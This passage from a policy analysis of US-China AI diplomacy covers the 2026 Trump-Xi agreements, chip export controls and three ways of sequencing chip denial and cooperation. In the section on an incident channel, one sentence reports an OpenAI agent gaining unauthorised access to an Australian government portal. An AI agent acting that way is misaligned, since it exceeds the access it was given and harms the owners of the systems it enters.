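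|---|---|---|
| Status: a state will not enforce a hierarchy that ranks it as the threat | It must end first | China sees the chip controls and the joint regime as one hierarchy, and cares more about its rank than about the dangers the regime would reduce |
| Interest: both countries want to keep dangerous AI from third parties | It can continue | They fear the same third parties, and helping costs China little |
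| Leverage: denial gives Washington something to trade | It should end only in exchange for something | China's government wants American chips, and Washington is willing to sell them |
| Credibility: a policy that officials can change by press release is weak security for Chinese concessions | Ending it by policy alone is not enough | China would have to give up something lasting, with only Washington's word to protect it |

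### Two agreements and a new chip rule

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the second meeting, in Washington in September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The American account, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese account, which also appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

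The two governments used different names for the technology in their public statements. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing kept writing "AI", but said it "respects" Trump's switch (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). The difference is harmless in a summit announcement, but the two governments would need a single text to enforce a shared limit.

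In both versions, the AI item is three sentences long and does not mention chips, third countries, inspections or enforcement. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

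US and Chinese officials had already held the first session of the dialogue shortly before the September summit, as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether they held the November session. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. But neither his later account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the official Chinese account mentions a session of the dialogue.

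The two accounts of Shenzhen also differ on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These limits differ, since a drone that chose to fire on a single truck would break the first but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records only a general statement by Xi that AI must always remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

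On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, BIS announced its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on the day of the meeting. The Treasury had helped direct and write the rule, and its secretary had led the American work on the incident channel. Xi still used the meeting to call for closer coordination on AI safety.

Talks and chip denial can therefore coexist, as they did in 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and about two weeks later BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. But these agreements required very little of China. An alert channel does not oblige Beijing to restrain any Chinese company. Neither of the 2026 agreements set up joint enforcement, so nobody has tested whether China would police AI alongside a country that refuses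 to sell it the best chips.

### Rank inside a regime and outside it

Chinese officials care how Washington describes the relationship. The first item on their September list is a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, used the same phrase in New York in November. The Chinese word for "reciprocity", *duideng*, also means equal footing. A regime that named China as the danger would be hard to reconcile with that phrase.

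China has accepted nonproliferation duties while Washington treated it as a threat. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group after the United States imposed its arms embargo. In September 2026, with the chip controls in force, Xi agreed with Trump that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow jointly drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States and its allies embargoed advanced technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But the Soviet Union already had its own bombs, while China still cannot make chips as good as those Washington withholds.

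The status argument is therefore too broad if it means that China will never work with a country that classes it as a threat. China holds one of the five privileged positions in the nuclear regime, and the American arms embargo is a separate national policy. China would more plausibly refuse to enforce rules that themselves rank it at the bottom.

Under a joint rule, China could seize smuggled Nvidia chips bound for a criminal group abroad without losing status. But seizing chips smuggled in for Chinese companies that cannot get an American licence would mean helping the United States keep chips from China. Most known smuggling is of this second kind, so a regime that China could enforce without losing status would not address it.

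In July 2024 China suspended arms control and nonproliferation talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, which shows that even a separate grievance can interrupt cooperation. China could likewise suspend the AI dialogue over chips, though the November rule evidently did not lead it to do so before Shenzhen.

### How far a shared fear goes

Supporters of the interest argument can quote Xi, who told Trump in September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that terrorists using AI could endanger both countries and that an uncontrolled system could devastate both, but they disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe was. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought aggressive joint action was very difficult because both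 governments were eager to use AI to compete.

The two countries also share this fear less than they seem to. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race, and Chinese state-backed media had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Each side suspected that talk of catastrophe was meant to slow it down. The language softened around the summit, but Trump was still reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

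How far the argument holds depends on what Washington asks for. Either government could easily warn the other about a terrorist plot, but Chinese laboratories would lose customers if they had to stop publishing the weights of their best models, and chip denial probably makes that loss larger. A company that runs a model for its users needs chips for all of them, whereas users of published weights supply their own, as Airbnb does when it runs Alibaba's models on computers in the United States. A laboratory that is short of chips can therefore reach many more foreign users by publishing than by selling a service.

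If Washington asked Chinese laboratories to stop publishing their models while it limited the chips they could buy or rent, it would close their easiest route to foreign customers and make it harder to serve those customers by running the models themselves. The laboratories have other reasons to publish, including reputation and help from outside developers, so more chips would not necessarily persuade them to stop. But a shared interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists is least likely to be enough to secure an end to publication, the restriction that would matter most.

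### What a chip licence can buy

Washington has already offered China some chips without asking for restraint on AI in return. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that there had been a "paucity of orders". He thought China was trying to build its own supply but was probably many years behind.

The weak demand is surprising because smuggled Nvidia chips sell in China for up to twice the manufacturer's price. Chinese companies may want the chips while their government wants them to buy from Huawei. If so, denial gives Washington influence over the companies but not over the officials who would sign an agreement. The American requirement of a quarter of the revenue, or uncertainty about licences, may also have put buyers off. Or China may want better chips than the H200. Washington could then still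 offer something valuable, but at a higher risk to itself.

It is unclear what China has asked for on chips in private. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), written after the leaders' May meeting in Beijing, judged that China wanted to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. China's lists of results from September and its account of Shenzhen do not mention chips, though in Shenzhen Xi asked the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. China's Commerce Ministry appealed to the AI dialogue over the American ban on Chinese AI, which suggests that China would like the dialogue to cover trade restrictions as well as safety.

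If Beijing mainly wants to prevent new controls, Washington could offer to pause them without selling any more chips. In that case, the November rule might have strengthened the US bargaining position, because officials can offer to license more rentals under it. But it might equally have convinced Chinese officials that any restriction they negotiate away will return in another form.

The leverage argument also holds only if Washington would accept a good offer. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and praised Trump's "very firm line" on the H200. An administration that thinks its safety depends on staying ahead will treat chip denial as a goal in itself and will not trade much of its lead for Chinese promises. A government willing to trade cannot wait indefinitely, since each improvement in Huawei's chips makes an American licence less valuable.

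### Promises that a press release can undo

China has wanted predictability from Washington all year. To Vima (2026), carrying a Wall Street Journal report, described the "strategic stability" framework announced in May as Xi's attempt to make Trump more predictable for the rest of his term and beyond. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, wrote in early June that the summit had brought no new export controls, but there was a new one by mid-November.

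American officials can change other chip policies as quickly as they abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. From October 2022 to November 2026, BIS made at least five substantial changes to China's access to chips or chip components, about one a year. Four of the five tightened the controls. The fifth relaxed them for the H200 and is still in effect.

How long access to chips is likely to last matters to a government deciding what to give up for it. If Washington had a constant 50% chance each year of withdrawing access, the access would last two years on average. With a 10% chance it would last ten, so it would be worth about five times as much to China. Chips already delivered would keep working, which protects China to some extent. But if China had shown American inspectors where its largest data centres were, it could not take that information back when the licences stopped.

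China has seen the United States restore sanctions it had lifted under an agreement. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. In 2018 the first Trump administration withdrew and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. A treaty would formally last longer, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties too.

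If Washington broke a deal on chips, China could retaliate by restoring the rare-earth controls it suspended under the trade truce, so it does not have to rely only on American law or Trump's word. Mutual threats can hold together an agreement between governments that distrust each other, but they also make it fragile, since a quarrel over tariffs could end cooperation on AI. According to Ng, the truce currently expires on 10 January 2027.

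The credibility argument does not show that chip denial must end first. If American policy is so easy to reverse, China would gain little from an announcement that denial had ended, and would want terms that still protected it after a reversal.

### Keep denial and cooperate on third parties

The easiest sequence to begin is one the two governments have already started. The United States would keep its chip controls, and the two countries would cooperate only against dangers from elsewhere and on accidents with their own AI systems. Neither would have to change its laws. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust before tackling AI and chips. An alert channel could also be a relatively easy way to build trust.

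The government that had the first serious incident would have to act first. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an unreleased American model did the same to a Chinese hospital network, Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing before Chinese investigators worked it out. An honest warning would reveal some of the model's capabilities. But if American officials said nothing and China found out, Beijing would have little reason to report its own incidents. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which incidents they must report and how quickly, but they had not publicly done so by mid-November.

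This sequence could also fail by never getting past the easy steps. The two governments might exchange warnings about terrorists for years while their companies kept publishing models that terrorists could use. A new American restriction or a crisis over Taiwan could also lead China to suspend the channel when both countries most needed it.

### Relax denial in verified steps

A second approach would exchange chips for commitments in instalments. Suppose China wants 200,000 H200s, and the United States wants to inspect ten Chinese data centres to check what they are training. If one government had to deliver everything first, it could end up with nothing in return. If they instead exchanged 20,000 chips for one inspection in each of ten rounds, neither could lose more than a tenth of its side of the deal to a broken promise.

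Washington should probably move first, because its first step can be reversed. It could license the first 20,000 chips but hold the shipment until inspectors had visited the first data centre. If China refused the visit, Washington could cancel the licence without losing anything. If Washington cancelled after the visit, China would have revealed one site out of ten. A promise to add no chip controls for six months would be an even smaller first step, and Trump could make it when he and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

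Small steps are safer but slow. If each round took three months and the first began in January 2027, the tenth would end in mid-2029, after Trump had left office. Larger rounds would finish sooner, but each side would have more to lose in each. Once the last chips arrived, China would also have less reason to keep admitting inspectors. Washington could keep some influence by tying later generations of chips to continued inspections, if China still wanted the chips.

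Verification could fail as well. An inspector might confirm that one data centre was training only permitted models and know nothing about a second one 50 kilometres away. American critics would then say that Washington had strengthened China's armed forces in return for inspections that proved little. The offer may also not appeal to China, which has ordered few H200s even without inspections. Washington might have to add better chips to make it attractive, and would then lose more if China cheated.

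### Start with a joint regime

The most ambitious sequence would replace the American rules on China with shared ones at the outset, like those in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted. It answers the status argument best, because China would help write the rules. This sequence would also help with credibility if leaving the regime had worse consequences for the United States than changing a licensing policy does.

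Washington would have to give up its power to deny China chips unilaterally at the same time as Beijing admitted foreign inspectors to its data centres and restricted its laboratories. Each would make its largest concession before seeing whether the other kept its word. This sequence therefore requires the most trust, and the two governments have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other.

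A regime shared with China could easily fail before it began. The Senate might reject it, and so might China's leadership, which regards openness about military technology as voluntary. If both countries signed but inspections then broke down, the United States would have to rebuild its controls after China had received the chips. Washington could reduce that risk by starting with a low limit on chip sales to members, although China might see a special limit for itself as a continuation of the old hierarchy.

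This sequence also could not end denial before cooperation started. Negotiations would probably take years, and the American controls would stay in force until a treaty replaced them. China's negotiators would therefore have to write the shared rules while Washington still treated their country as the threat. They might agree if they expected equality at the end, but they would also have to believe that the next American president would sign what this one had negotiated.
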